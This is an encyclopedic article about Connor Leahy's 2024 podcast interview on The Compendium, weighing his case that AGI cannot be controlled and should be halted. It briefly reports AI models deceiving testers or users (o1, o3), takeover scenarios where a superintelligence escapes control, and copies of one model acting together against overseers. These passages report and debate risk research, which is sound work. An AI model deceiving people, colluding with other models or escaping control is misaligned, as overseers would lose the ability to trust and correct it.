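# Connor Leahy on The Compendium and halting AGI: the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode of November 2024

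## The episode, The Compendium and the people behind them

The Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024) is a podcast interview about the danger that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would lead to human extinction. AGI is roughly an AI system that can do anything a person can do at a computer. The institute, a nonprofit, published the interview on 22 November 2024. In March 2023 it had published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, interviewed Connor Leahy, who had signed the letter and had been on the show before. Leahy was then chief executive of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. The interview was prompted by *The Compendium*, a long online document about extinction risk from AI that Leahy had just published with four co-authors.

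The conversation runs just under two hours. The institute divides it into eight chapters, but it doesn't always follow the chapter headings. Most of the discussion of how to control AI, for example, is under a heading about jobs.

| Start | Chapter | What Docker and Leahy discuss |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The Compendium | Why the authors wrote it; whether anyone should build AGI |
| 15:25 | The motivations of AGI corps | Who wants AGI and why; racing China |
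| 31:17 | AI is grown, not written | Why developers do not understand their own models |
| 52:59 | A science of intelligence | What a real theory would have to predict; automation and GDP |
| 1:07:50 | Jobs, work, and AGI | Entry-level jobs, then mostly the alignment problem |
| 1:23:19 | Superintelligence | How losing control might look from the inside; what policy should do first |
| 1:37:42 | Open-source AI | Whether a big lab or a few hackers get to AGI first |
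| 1:45:07 | What can we do? | Small things that listeners can do |

About an hour and 27 minutes into the episode, Leahy says that "the US is a day before the election", which dates the recording to 4 November 2024, eighteen days before its release. His remarks about current AI, such as that a company cannot yet replace a senior engineer with a chatbot, refer to the systems of that autumn: GPT-4, Claude, Llama 3, and a ChatGPT that had only recently begun to show the word "thinking" before it answered.

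Leahy first became known for giving away language models. In July 2020, he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's model from that year. EleutherAI released a large training dataset and then a series of open models. One of them, GPT-J, was the largest open model of GPT-3's type when it came out in June 2021. The last model in the series from Leahy's time there came out in February 2022 and had 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

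He co-founded Conjecture a month later to do applied research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want. He ran the company until 2026, when he announced that it was winding down. His co-author Andrea Miotti leads ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Leahy became its US Director in 2026. In the episode, he refers listeners to the group's 2024 policy proposals, *A Narrow Path*.

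### Why they wrote The Compendium

Docker introduces Leahy as the document's author, and Leahy immediately corrects him, saying that it was a team project and that he probably did not contribute the most. He does take credit for deciding that someone should write it, and says he "roped everyone else in".

He gives three reasons. The arguments about AI risk were scattered across blog posts and interviews, and he wanted them in one place. Most came from technical people writing for other technical people, with jargon and philosophical assumptions that an ordinary reader does not need. And some arguments, mainly about the politics of AI, had not appeared anywhere this clearly, because many of the people who could make them had conflicts of interest.

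Docker asks for an example of something new. Leahy concedes that someone has surely made each point before, then describes a scene he says is common in Washington. People from the AI safety movement tell a policymaker that AI may literally kill everybody, the policymaker asks whether to ban it, and they say no. Leahy attributes this to two factions within the movement that mistake each other for allies. He says one wants to stop AGI from causing a catastrophe, while the other wants to build it and thinks this is acceptable as long as they are in control. He places the company Anthropic and the funder Open Philanthropy where the two mix. He wants to "drive a wedge" between the factions because he thinks people cannot coordinate while they are wrong about who is on their side.

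Leahy says he can name names because his money "doesn't really depend on anyone". He may not depend on the funders he criticises, but he had a stake in the debate, since he ran an AI company and one of his co-authors ran a campaign for legal limits on AI.

### What the document argues

Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Miotti and Adam Shimi wrote *The Compendium* for readers with no prior knowledge of AI. They announced it in the autumn of 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion board for people who try to do the most good they can. They admit that most of their points are old, but say that no single document had laid out the whole worldview.

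*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, says in a short summary on its front page that companies driven by ideology are racing to build AI smarter than humans, that the big technology firms back them and that governments are being drawn in. If the companies succeed, it says, it is "game over", because "no one knows how to keep control of these AIs".

The longer summary begins with the present state of AI. The Compendium argues that progress comes from brute force and is "bottlenecked by resources, not insights", so more money and computing power keep producing more capable systems. Because nobody has a formal theory of intelligence that could settle whether AGI is possible, The Compendium relies on the observation that AI is passing human benchmarks faster and faster.

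The Compendium argues that an AI that can do every task a person does on a computer can also do AI research. It would then improve quickly into superintelligence, and later into something The Compendium compares to a god. Humans have wiped out many species without malice, by reshaping the world for their own purposes, and The Compendium expects AI to treat humans with the same indifference.

The Compendium argues that living alongside such a system would take breakthroughs worthy of Nobel Prizes, billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that have so far resisted science. It says that technical safety research is not on track and that current governance cannot stop the race, partly because the companies in the race have co-opted many of these efforts. It also sorts the people who want AGI into five groups. It ends with a call to oppose the race and to build global institutions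 mature enough to handle the technology, a goal it describes as possible but far off.

The Compendium is more confident on its front page than in its summary, where it only suspects that there is too little time to solve the problem of control. If time is short, slowing the race down would help, and buying time is the first thing Leahy asks for when Docker raises policy.

### The first readers

Leahy and his colleagues called *The Compendium* a living document and asked critics to say where the argument lost them. They got one comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, from a reader puzzled by a footnote that gave the cost of training per million tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). The reader pointed out that this figure means little by itself because it depends on the model's size and the chips' efficiency.

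Commenters in a much busier thread, on a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, found more definite mistakes. The Compendium had compared the estimated $43,000 cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 with a current price of $20. But the $20 paid for a version with 124 million parameters, and the $43,000 estimate was for one with 1.5 billion. Training the larger version now cost about $250, so the cost had fallen roughly 170-fold, not 2,000-fold. A co-author conceded the mix-up, promised to fix it and said the point still stood. It does, since a 170-fold fall in five years is still enormous.

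The Compendium made a stranger error about electricity. It named power consumption as the most likely obstacle to further growth in AI, and put a data centre's use at up to that of 1,000 American households. A reader calculated that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 150 megawatts, as much as some 121,000 households. Perhaps the authors meant the energy used to train one model, but the figure would still be too low, since training the largest Llama 3 model used as much electricity as about 3,800 households use in a year. The error made the main obstacle to the authors' forecast look far smaller than it was. They replied that they would check the maths and, if the reader was right, change the reasoning along with the numbers.

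The Compendium also originally said that the first cluster of 100,000 chips would go online later that year, but Elon Musk's company xAI had been running one since September. A patch corrected the error.

Two other complaints concerned fairness. The Compendium accused Anthropic of contradicting itself by releasing its chatbot, Claude, after saying that it did not want to speed up AI progress. A reader supplied the rest of the quoted passage, in which Anthropic explains that it held back the first Claude in 2022 and began releasing it once the gap to other public systems had narrowed. One can still think Anthropic acted wrongly, but the shortened quotation made a policy change that the company had explained look like hypocrisy. I think this is a worse fault than bad arithmetic, because The Compendium was meant to expose bad faith.

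Another reader objected to a passage about OpenAI's model o1. The Compendium had described people who doubted reports of the model's deceptive behaviour as explaining danger away. The reader argued that the doubts were reasonable because the testers had induced the deception while measuring the model's capabilities. The authors had heard this from several people and said they would reread the evidence, then either correct the passage or make their criticism clearer.

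Other comments were about the tone. One reader disliked the phrase "machines of hateful competition" because he or she thought indifferent machines were more likely and dangerous enough. The same reader thought that the prologue's talk of evil triumphing if good people do nothing would make the authors sound as if they saw AI developers as villains. The authors replied that they had deliberately chosen an adversarial tone for the prologue and were waiting to see whether it put people off. When someone else suggested admitting early on how crazy the claim sounds to a layperson, one of the authors said that this sort of hedging makes a writer seem more uncertain and defensive than he is.

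Some readers wanted more from the ending. One remarked that The Compendium calls this the most important issue in the world, then seems to tell people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends. An author replied that they had a section on how such small acts add up to preventing extinction, but cut it at the last minute because they could not get it right in time. Others found no detailed argument for the risk of extinction. Nearly all of these critics already knew the field, so the thread is poor evidence of how the document struck the newcomers it was meant for.

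### What Leahy means by AGI, ASI and alignment

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that AGI is "a system that can do everything a human could at a computer". This definition leaves out physical work and does not require consciousness or understanding. By his account, ChatGPT could already do many of his tasks as a chief executive, but it was not AGI because it could not do all of them. The written summary first describes AGI as an intelligence that exceeds that of humans, and only later gives the test of computer tasks.

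Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system smarter than all of humanity put together. Leahy expects it to follow AGI within about six months. This forecast is not part of the definition, so a reader can accept his definitions and still expect the gap to last years.

*The Compendium* uses a fairly standard definition of alignment, the ability to steer AI systems toward the goals, preferences and ethical principles of a person or group. In the interview Leahy takes a more unusual approach and asks how to causally connect what people want to what happens in the world. He argues that once an ASI exists, it decides what happens, so human wishes can affect the future only through it. By his definition, a polite and obedient chatbot is not yet much evidence of alignment. He describes the job of government in almost the same words, as building a system larger than any person that still produces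 what its citizens want. A forum reader complained that the document treated alignment far more broadly than it defined it, and the interview suggests that the breadth was intended.

### Whether anyone should ever build it

Leahy does not think "that Anthropic or any other private corporation should be building AGI. Period." He then qualifies this by saying that they should not build it, at least in the foreseeable future.

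Docker asks whether he means never. Leahy says the decision belongs to "humanity" or to "democracy", not to him, and that he would like a vote and respect for his human rights, the same as everybody else. He says it would be morally evil, or very close to it, for someone to settle the question for the rest of the world by building AGI first. Even if he badly wanted to live in a world with AGI, he says, he would have no right to force it on people who did not.

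So he wants a prohibition on companies now, with no end date, and he leaves the distant future open. That goes well beyond the six-month pause he signed up to in 2023 but stops short of a permanent ban. The written summary fits this reading, since it expresses hope for institutions able to develop technology "conscientiously and justly", which would be odd if nobody were ever to develop it. The word "private" does not mean that governments may go ahead. Leahy tells Docker that the danger grows if nation states join the race.

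He is vaguer about how the choice would work. One country's voters are not all of humanity, and if they voted to build AGI, they would impose it on every other country, which is what he objects to when a company does it. He also says that the first aim of policy must always be to avoid a world containing an ASI that people have not brought under control. If the public voted to build one next year, it would be exercising the right he defends but violating that aim, and he does not say which should take priority.

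## Why Leahy thinks AGI could not be controlled

Leahy thinks no company can build AGI safely, however careful it is, and his case for a ban depends heavily on this claim. Developers do not understand how their own systems work, and he expects the methods that keep a chatbot polite to fail on any system smarter than the people applying them.

### Grown, not written

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. To make a modern AI model, developers choose the general design of a neural network, a large web of simple calculations, then run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers in it until its output fits the data. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that this amounts to growing a program on top of a huge pile of data. Because nobody writes the rules the finished model uses to answer questions, developers can't look them up when it does something odd.

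He compares this with Oracle's database, which large companies have relied on for decades. A programmer called oraguy wrote on the forum Hacker News that it had close to 25 million lines of code (Leahy says 20 million). The code depends on thousands of settings called flags, and an engineer may need to understand 20 of them to predict what one piece will do. Changing a single line breaks thousands of tests. In Leahy's retelling, the engineer fiddles with flags until the tests pass, adds another flag for the new special case, and waits months for the change to go in. Leahy is certain that the database has horrific security flaws and that Oracle has no practical way to find them all.

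The mess in Oracle's code at least slows its development, because every feature makes the next one harder to add. Neural networks are harder to understand than Oracle's code, but this doesn't slow developers in the same way, because they can make the networks more capable by adding data and chips. Leahy calls this the worst of both worlds.

Some complicated software avoids the problems of Oracle's. Willison (2025) quotes the maker of SQLite, a much smaller database, who says that bugs "dropped to a trickle" once his team adopted aviation-standard tests. The team spends about half its time writing new tests, and can make major changes without worrying about breaking something. SQLite's developers can test their code piece by piece, but Leahy says that nobody can do this with a neural network.

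AI companies check their models with evaluations, which give the whole model a set of tasks and count the successes. Leahy regards this as trial and error. A software test typically calls one function and checks the result, so a failure points to the faulty code. Leahy overstates the contrast in one respect, because ordinary tests also miss whatever nobody thought to check. Oracle's millions of tests have not made its database safe. The bigger difference is that a developer who finds a fault in a neural network has no line of code to repair.

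Docker objects that OpenAI has sold a useful chatbot for years without anything going fantastically wrong. Leahy replies that plenty has gone wrong, and lists better scams, deepfakes, artists losing their livelihoods, and social media on which he can no longer tell whether he is arguing with a person. He grants that these harms are not deadly, but expects deadly ones once a model can replace a person altogether. He asks Docker how he would feel if OpenAI announced that it would release 80 billion virtual humans onto the internet next week.

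### From small tasks to superintelligence

Leahy does not think intelligence has a secret ingredient that machines lack. He breaks his own job as a chief executive into talking to people, guessing what they think, reasoning about products, making decisions and writing. He expected longer memory and better coherence to let AI do the tasks that ChatGPT could not yet do. When Docker asks about agency, Leahy dismisses the word as pseudoscientific. Docker rephrases it as the ability to pursue a goal over a longer time, and Leahy replies that AI is getting exponentially better at that.

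The research group METR measures something close to this: how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. *AI 157*, a 2026 newsletter, gives 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though a reader objected that METR's own staff had called the measurement noisy. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also describes exponential improvement, and suggests the curve may have recently bent upward as developers use AI to build AI, but its graphs show the author's intuitions rather than data.

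Docker doubts that the last stretch will be quick. At 18 he decided not to get a driving licence because self-driving cars seemed so close. Leahy answers with an invented example. Suppose progress has doubled every two years for a century and now stands at 3 units. Someone who extends a straight line through that century will expect reaching 100 units to take more than 3,000 years. But five more doublings, or ten years, would bring progress to 96 units, and it would reach 100 after about 10.1 years. Leahy's own figure is "6 years or 12 years".

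The arithmetic supports Leahy's general point but doesn't apply to reliability, which Docker had asked about. A car that completes 50% of its trips safely can't keep doubling that rate, because it can't exceed 100%. Its error rate can shrink exponentially, but if it halves every two years, getting from one failure in 10 trips to one in 1,000 takes about 13 years. Leahy's remark that someone halfway there is only one unit of time from the end is therefore wrong for reliability. He does say he doesn't mean the example literally, and he points out that Waymo's driverless cars already worked in San Francisco.

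Leahy expects ASI to follow AGI within six months, mainly because an AGI can be copied. A company that has one AGI can run it on millions of chips at once. The copies never tire or get bored, they may work tens or thousands of times faster than a human researcher, and when one learns something, it can share it with the others within a second. AI research is done on computers, so the copies can also build their own successors.

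Leahy also says that the first AGI will probably be clunky and use a billion times more resources than it needs to. If it uses most of them in training, the company can still run many copies afterwards without needing so much for each one. If it needs a whole data centre to run, the company won't be able to run a million copies right away. AI research also requires experiments, and the copies would have to share the chips for running them. Leahy gives no figures for any of this, so his six-month estimate is a guess about both hardware and intelligence.

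Leahy doesn't expect an AGI takeover to look like a war, or even to be especially frightening. In his scenario, markets and politics behave strangely, and new technology appears without anyone knowing who made it. The few people who guess correctly what is happening can't make themselves heard, and most people never realise that anything is wrong before they stop existing.

### Would it kill everyone?

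Even if an ASI escapes human control, it needs some reason to do things that kill people. In the interview, Leahy compares humans to chimps in a zoo whose keeper will probably stop feeding them. He refers listeners who want a fuller justification to The Compendium, where he and his colleagues rely mostly on a comparison with species that humans wiped out through indifference. On another podcast in March 2025, Leahy and Alfour again drew on the way humans dominate less intelligent species.

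One of the forum readers who found no detailed argument for extinction did not count this analogy as one. The authors conceded that several people, especially technical readers, had asked for more detail here, and said they were working on it. Another reader used the analogy to argue the opposite, saying that as humans have become more intelligent, they have created zoos and nature reserves and are now trying to bring back the mammoth. Someone else asked why a small difference in values should do so much more harm as a system gains power, given that chatbots already seem to know human values and mostly act on them.

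The usual argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, land and computing power, and a system strong enough to take them would not have to leave any for people. The argument assumes that the system pursues its goal without limit, which readers who see chatbots as broadly decent have no reason to accept. Others disagreed about whether many AIs could act together. One compared an AI takeover to a military coup, which is hard for generals to organise because their subordinates may report them. Another replied that copies of one model would share nearly the same values and could act almost as a single agent.

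Leahy's policy could be justified even if losing control of an ASI did not lead to extinction. He thinks people lose all say over the future once an ASI is out of control, "whether we die immediately or we hang around for a little bit", and that would be reason enough not to build one. But extinction is the headline claim of both The Compendium and the episode, and the support for it is thin.

### What feedback teaches

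Docker asks why OpenAI's success in making ChatGPT nicer doesn't count as progress on alignment. Much of that success comes from having people or other models judge a model's answers, then training it to favor the kinds of answers they like. Leahy describes this as hitting the AI with a stick until it stops doing what the developers dislike, then publishing a paper about it.

Leahy's main objection to training on feedback is that it rewards whatever pleases the judge. If a false answer convinces the judge, training reinforces it as it would a true one. His example is a dog that has had breakfast and begs the next person who gets up for another. More feedback of this kind may well teach a dog, or a model, to beg better. He says that fixing a bug in a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into a form a machine can execute, is closer to real alignment, because it makes the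 machine follow someone's instructions more exactly.

He also thinks that chatbots are far too unreliable to serve as a model for ASI. A system that decides correctly 999 times in 1,000 makes an excellent assistant, but if it made a million decisions a day about power grids and armies, it would get 1,000 of them wrong. Leahy compares better feedback to a taller ladder, which is useful on Earth but will never reach the Moon, because getting there required inventing the rocket.

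### A researcher who changed his mind

David Dalrymple, by contrast, has become much less worried about AI. He ran Safeguarded AI, a British government-funded programme that assumed advanced AI would be unsafe and sought to contain it and check its output with mathematical proofs. He recalls that Leahy thought this work would take 30 to 60 years, while he himself estimated five to ten. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said his estimate of the chance of doom had fallen from 70-something per cent in 2022 to under 5%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* gives a different starting point, reporting that he cut his estimate in January 2026 from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

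Dalrymple believes that models learn a general sense of good and evil from human writing, and that its parts are connected. Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code may also start praising Hitler. Dalrymple expects the reverse too, so that training a model on any real virtue, with a wise enough judge, makes it better overall. Training it only to pass tests makes it worse overall, because deception is one way to pass. He thinks this happened to OpenAI's o3, which he calls "a pathological liar". He and Leahy agree that crude feedback can teach a model to lie, but Dalrymple thinks developers can and will use better feedback, since people don't want to buy a dishonest product.

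Dalrymple, under his pen name davidad, debated this with Leahy's co-author Gabriel Alfour in *Is there a natural abstraction of good*. They agreed that language models still often try to deceive their users. Dalrymple compared such models to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. Alfour didn't think the models had that kind of understanding. He said that they give contradictory moral answers depending on how someone asks, and that outside familiar situations, humans have no reliable moral knowledge for them to absorb.

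The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, imagined an AI that does three months of work from a single request but has a one in 1,000 chance of actively betraying its user. Dalrymple proposed having about 20 AIs work together. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, and they fail independently, the chance that a majority defects is far below one in a trillion trillion. But copies of one model may well share the same flaw, in which case their failures would not be independent. Dalrymple thinks giving them different standing instructions is probably enough, though also using different models would be better.

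Dalrymple's low estimate of the odds of doom is a weaker rebuttal to Leahy than it looks. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to work out such odds, and that people mean different things by doom. Dalrymple thinks it "one hundred percent inevitable" that biological humans will gradually lose power to AI but doesn't think this is necessarily bad, while Leahy would call much the same future "game over". Dalrymple also admits that his evidence, largely from long conversations with models, is of a kind he can't pass on to others.

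### Small steps and large ones

Leahy accepts that alignment could proceed by trial and improvement. After each new model, everyone would switch off their chips and not build the next one until they had understood every neuron, worked out a formal theory and fixed all the bugs. He thinks this would work but doesn't call it realistic. He says companies instead take the largest step they think they can get away with, as often as possible. By his analogy, a chemist can make explosives safely, but not by mixing the ingredients as fast as possible to get the biggest bang.

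Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it. New models are expensive and improve fairly smoothly, so he doesn't expect any one of them to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

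The disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones, and whether there will be time to learn new ones. If Leahy is right about the six months between AGI and ASI, companies will have little time to correct their mistakes. Leike himself says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Windows on Theory takes the middle position that more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. None of this shows that small steps fail, but Leahy is right that success with today's chatbots doesn't test whether they work on superhuman systems, the hardest case.

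### The missing science of intelligence

To take small steps, a developer needs to know how large the next one will be. Leahy wants a science that could prove statements such as "to drive a car, a system must be at least this intelligent". With enough such results, a company could know before training a model what the model would be unable to do.

The nearest thing the industry has is scaling laws, which are regularities found by experiment that relate a model's size, data and computing power to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the part of the loss that training can remove by about the same proportion. Companies can use these laws to decide whether to spend money on a larger model or more data. But nobody can tell from the predicted loss alone whether the model will be able to drive, hack or deceive. Leahy compares scaling laws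 to the work of Victorian naturalists, who correctly saw that lions and tigers were related but knew nothing of genetics.

His example of a real result is a theorem about sorting. He attributes it to algorithmic information theory but warns that he may have the name wrong, and he does, because that theory deals with the length of the shortest program that can produce a given output. The theorem he means is about how many comparisons a program needs to sort a list. A list of *n* different items can be in *n*! possible orders, and each comparison of two items has two outcomes, so *k* comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᵏ orders. To sort every list, a program needs 2ᵏ ≥ *n*!, which makes *k* grow roughly as *n* log *n*. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so some lists require at least 22 comparisons.

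The theorem therefore limits how fast a program can sort but doesn't require the program to be complex, and a sorting program can be a few lines long. Methods that don't compare items, such as counting how often each number occurs, are not subject to the limit. The theorem is still a fair example of proving in advance that a task needs a minimum of some resource. Leahy thinks a similar proof about driving is generations away, and perhaps harder than the most famous open problem in computer science, P versus NP. Conjecture's 2023 proposal, cognitive emulation, was an attempt to limit a system's abilities without waiting for such a theory.

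### How his forecasts have fared

In November 2024 Leahy put the deadline "in the next couple of years". Two years later, AI could do far more paid work but had not met his definition of AGI. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

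By that measure, the best agent still falls short of a professional on more than half of the projects. Leahy could argue that these are just more small tasks for AI to learn, but a system that can't yet do them isn't AGI in his sense. His deadline was therefore early, though it does not look absurd after a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

His claim about scaffolding, the ordinary software that lets a model plan and use tools, has held up less well. He thought that someone who knew how to build it properly could turn a model of GPT-4's level into AGI. He even said that a few very lucky hackers with Llama 3 and some gaming graphics cards could already do it. Models much stronger than GPT-4 still fall short of AGI, even with better scaffolding, though this doesn't rule out that some unknown method could have made GPT-4 into AGI.

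Leahy also said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI came from the open-source world, where people gamble on stranger ideas, though he thought a large company more likely. No such breakthrough has come yet. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed ones. A gap that short is still a problem for anyone hoping to control AGI by controlling a few companies.

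On jobs, Docker objected that economists could not see automation in the official numbers. Leahy replied that GDP is a poor measure, since Wikipedia is enormously valuable and adds almost nothing to it. He suggested pricing everything ChatGPT had written at a human hourly wage and guessed that the total might exceed the whole economy. This comparison proves less than he thinks, because nobody would have bought most of that text at that price. Leahy accepted that employment is a clearer measure but said jobs change slowly. He expected skilled computer work to lose its value, while people whom employers pay to take responsibility, such as senior lawyers, would gain for a time.

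## Who is racing to AGI, and why Leahy rejects the case for racing

Many of the people building AGI have warned for years that it could be catastrophic. Leahy says they are building it anyway because of what they believe and the pressure they are under, but he doesn't think either excuses them.

### The five groups

Docker suggests that AI companies differ from tobacco companies because many people in them want to create a beautiful world as well as make money. Leahy agrees. He says the race has an ideological, "even religious" side, and that a Wall Street analyst couldn't have made sense of it before the recent hype. He sorts the people who want AGI into five overlapping groups.

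| Group | What they want | Leahy's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Utopists | To build AGI first and use it to create a utopia | Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei; OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever; effective altruists |
| Big tech | Power | Microsoft, Google, Amazon |
| Accelerationists | All new technology, which they consider good in itself | Libertarians, none by name |
| Zealots | For AI to replace humanity | Google co-founder Larry Page; the AI scientists Rich Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber |
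| Opportunists | Money and influence from whatever is booming | People who were in blockchain before |

Leahy's evidence about Page is a story that Page called Elon Musk a speciesist for not wanting AI to eradicate humans. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the book *Life 3.0* describes Page arguing that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. This fits Leahy's description fairly well, though someone can welcome digital minds without wanting humans eradicated.

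Leahy considers the zealots a small camp. He is more worried about big tech and the utopists, but seems to contradict himself about which is worse. He calls big tech "more dangerous", then four minutes later calls the utopists "the biggest problem".

If AGI were far off, Leahy would prefer big tech to be in charge. A company that only wants profit and power may be ruthless, but a government can predict how it will respond to a law. Someone who expects utopia can justify almost any risk to reach it, and Leahy cites the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX as an example of where such thinking leads. If AGI is close and the utopists have convinced big tech of this, the most competent companies will be spending their money on the utopists' project.

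Leahy thinks this is already happening. Small companies run by idealists started the race, and then Google backed DeepMind, Microsoft backed OpenAI and Amazon backed Anthropic. Even warnings about AI contributed. Justen remarks in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the man most responsible for warning the world about extinction from AI also helped launch DeepMind.

Leahy expected big tech to absorb the utopists, but Anthropic has competed successfully. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

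### Why the worried keep building

Leahy says most bad things happen because of bad systems, not evil people. The head of an AI company who expects others to race has a reason to race too. If he refuses, somebody who cares less about the danger takes his place. People who care enough to refuse don't join such a company, or they leave. So Leahy learns nothing from an AI executive who says the risk is acceptable, just as he would learn nothing from an oil executive who doubts climate change.

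This is a good reason to discount an executive's reassurance, but not to ignore the executive's arguments. The same reasoning applies to Leahy's side, since people who think the risk is small are unlikely to campaign against AGI.

The comparison with the oil executive also leaves out that the race seems to have favoured people who accept that AGI is dangerous but think they should build it anyway. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, puts Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10–25%.

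Musk, for example, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Leahy concedes that this reasoning may be rational for each person, but he still calls anyone who acts on it "the bad guy", because the race consists of people who reason this way.

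He thinks such a person should "stop, drop, and catch fire", meaning go to the government, the United Nations and every newspaper that will listen. If he were Amodei, he would tell the president that he couldn't stop alone and needed help stopping everyone.

### The careful builders' reasons

Leahy aims his wedge at the people in his Washington story who warn of extinction but oppose a ban. He thinks they oppose it because they want to build AGI themselves.

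Amodei gives a different explanation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He writes that most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology, so safety advocates asked only for transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data on AI's effects on work. He says these measures were not enough but "felt like all that was possible".

Amodei (2026) also gives reasons for building AI at all in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. A careful company at the front can develop safeguards that others copy. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

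Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it has a drawback. Leading gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. The recruits' influence is also limited. A rival may copy a testing policy to attract staff, but it seems less likely to give up a lucrative model for the same reason.

A person can coherently believe that AI might kill everyone and that a ban would fail or make things worse, so the scene in Washington doesn't prove bad faith. But Leahy is right that the two factions want different laws and that a politician ought to know which one is speaking. The factions also disagree about the facts. Amodei thinks AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, while Leahy thinks nobody will manage it in a race.

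### Tobacco, oil and the Altman hearing

Leahy says AI companies are using exactly the same tactics as tobacco, asbestos and oil companies by avoiding their critics' arguments, spreading doubt and stalling with requests for more studies. He parodies the industry's enthusiasm for evaluations as a request for "more evaluations of lung cancer". He thinks no corporation truly wants regulation, only voluntary commitments and technical standards it can set itself.

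The history of tobacco fits this description, but AI companies have behaved differently. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to demand more evidence rather than fight the science directly. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies instead flood the public with talk of future risks.

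Companies still use the older method of disputing the evidence where the harm is more immediate. Kayser-Bril reports that in a 2026 court case about addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak. AI companies also resist particular rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, reports that OpenAI has argued against restrictions on its use of copyrighted material by saying they would hurt America in the race with China.

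Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, draws the same comparison more cautiously in *The Hopium Wars*. He says the record of tobacco and asbestos companies is a reason to scrutinise what AI companies say about safety. That is easier to defend than Leahy's claim that they are all following one plan to deceive.

Leahy's main example of deception is an exchange between Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Senator Richard Blumenthal. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". According to Leahy, Blumenthal read this out and assumed it referred to jobs, and Altman replied, "yes, of course, Senator".

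The transcript of the 16 May 2023 hearing contains no such reply. Blumenthal did quote the line, suggested Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about employment and predicted that better jobs would come, without correcting the senator. Another witness, the AI critic Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. When Blumenthal returned to the question, Altman said the industry could do significant harm to the world, but did not mention extinction.

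Leahy's quotation is therefore wrong, but his complaint is mostly fair, because Altman had an easy chance to explain what he meant and didn't take it. At the same hearing, though, Altman proposed a government agency to license the most capable models, and within weeks he signed the statement on extinction. Both actions suggest that he wasn't trying very hard to hide the danger from the public, if he was trying at all.

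### The entente strategy

The most influential argument for racing is that somebody worse will otherwise win. Amodei set out one version, the "entente strategy," in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep its adversaries from getting advanced chips. It would use its lead, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority, and would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Eventually its adversaries would do better by accepting the offer than by competing.

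Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case that June in *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and wanted the United States to build it first through a government project. He also thought a comfortable lead would make development safer, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to fix a problem and still be ahead.

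Leahy says the people behind this strategy "gaslight and confuse and lie to" the American government so that it will help them build their utopia. He offers no evidence that they are insincere, and both men published their reasoning. He also says the strategy barely existed two years earlier, but fear of Chinese AI is older. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces export controls under President Biden partly to a belief that the first country with AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

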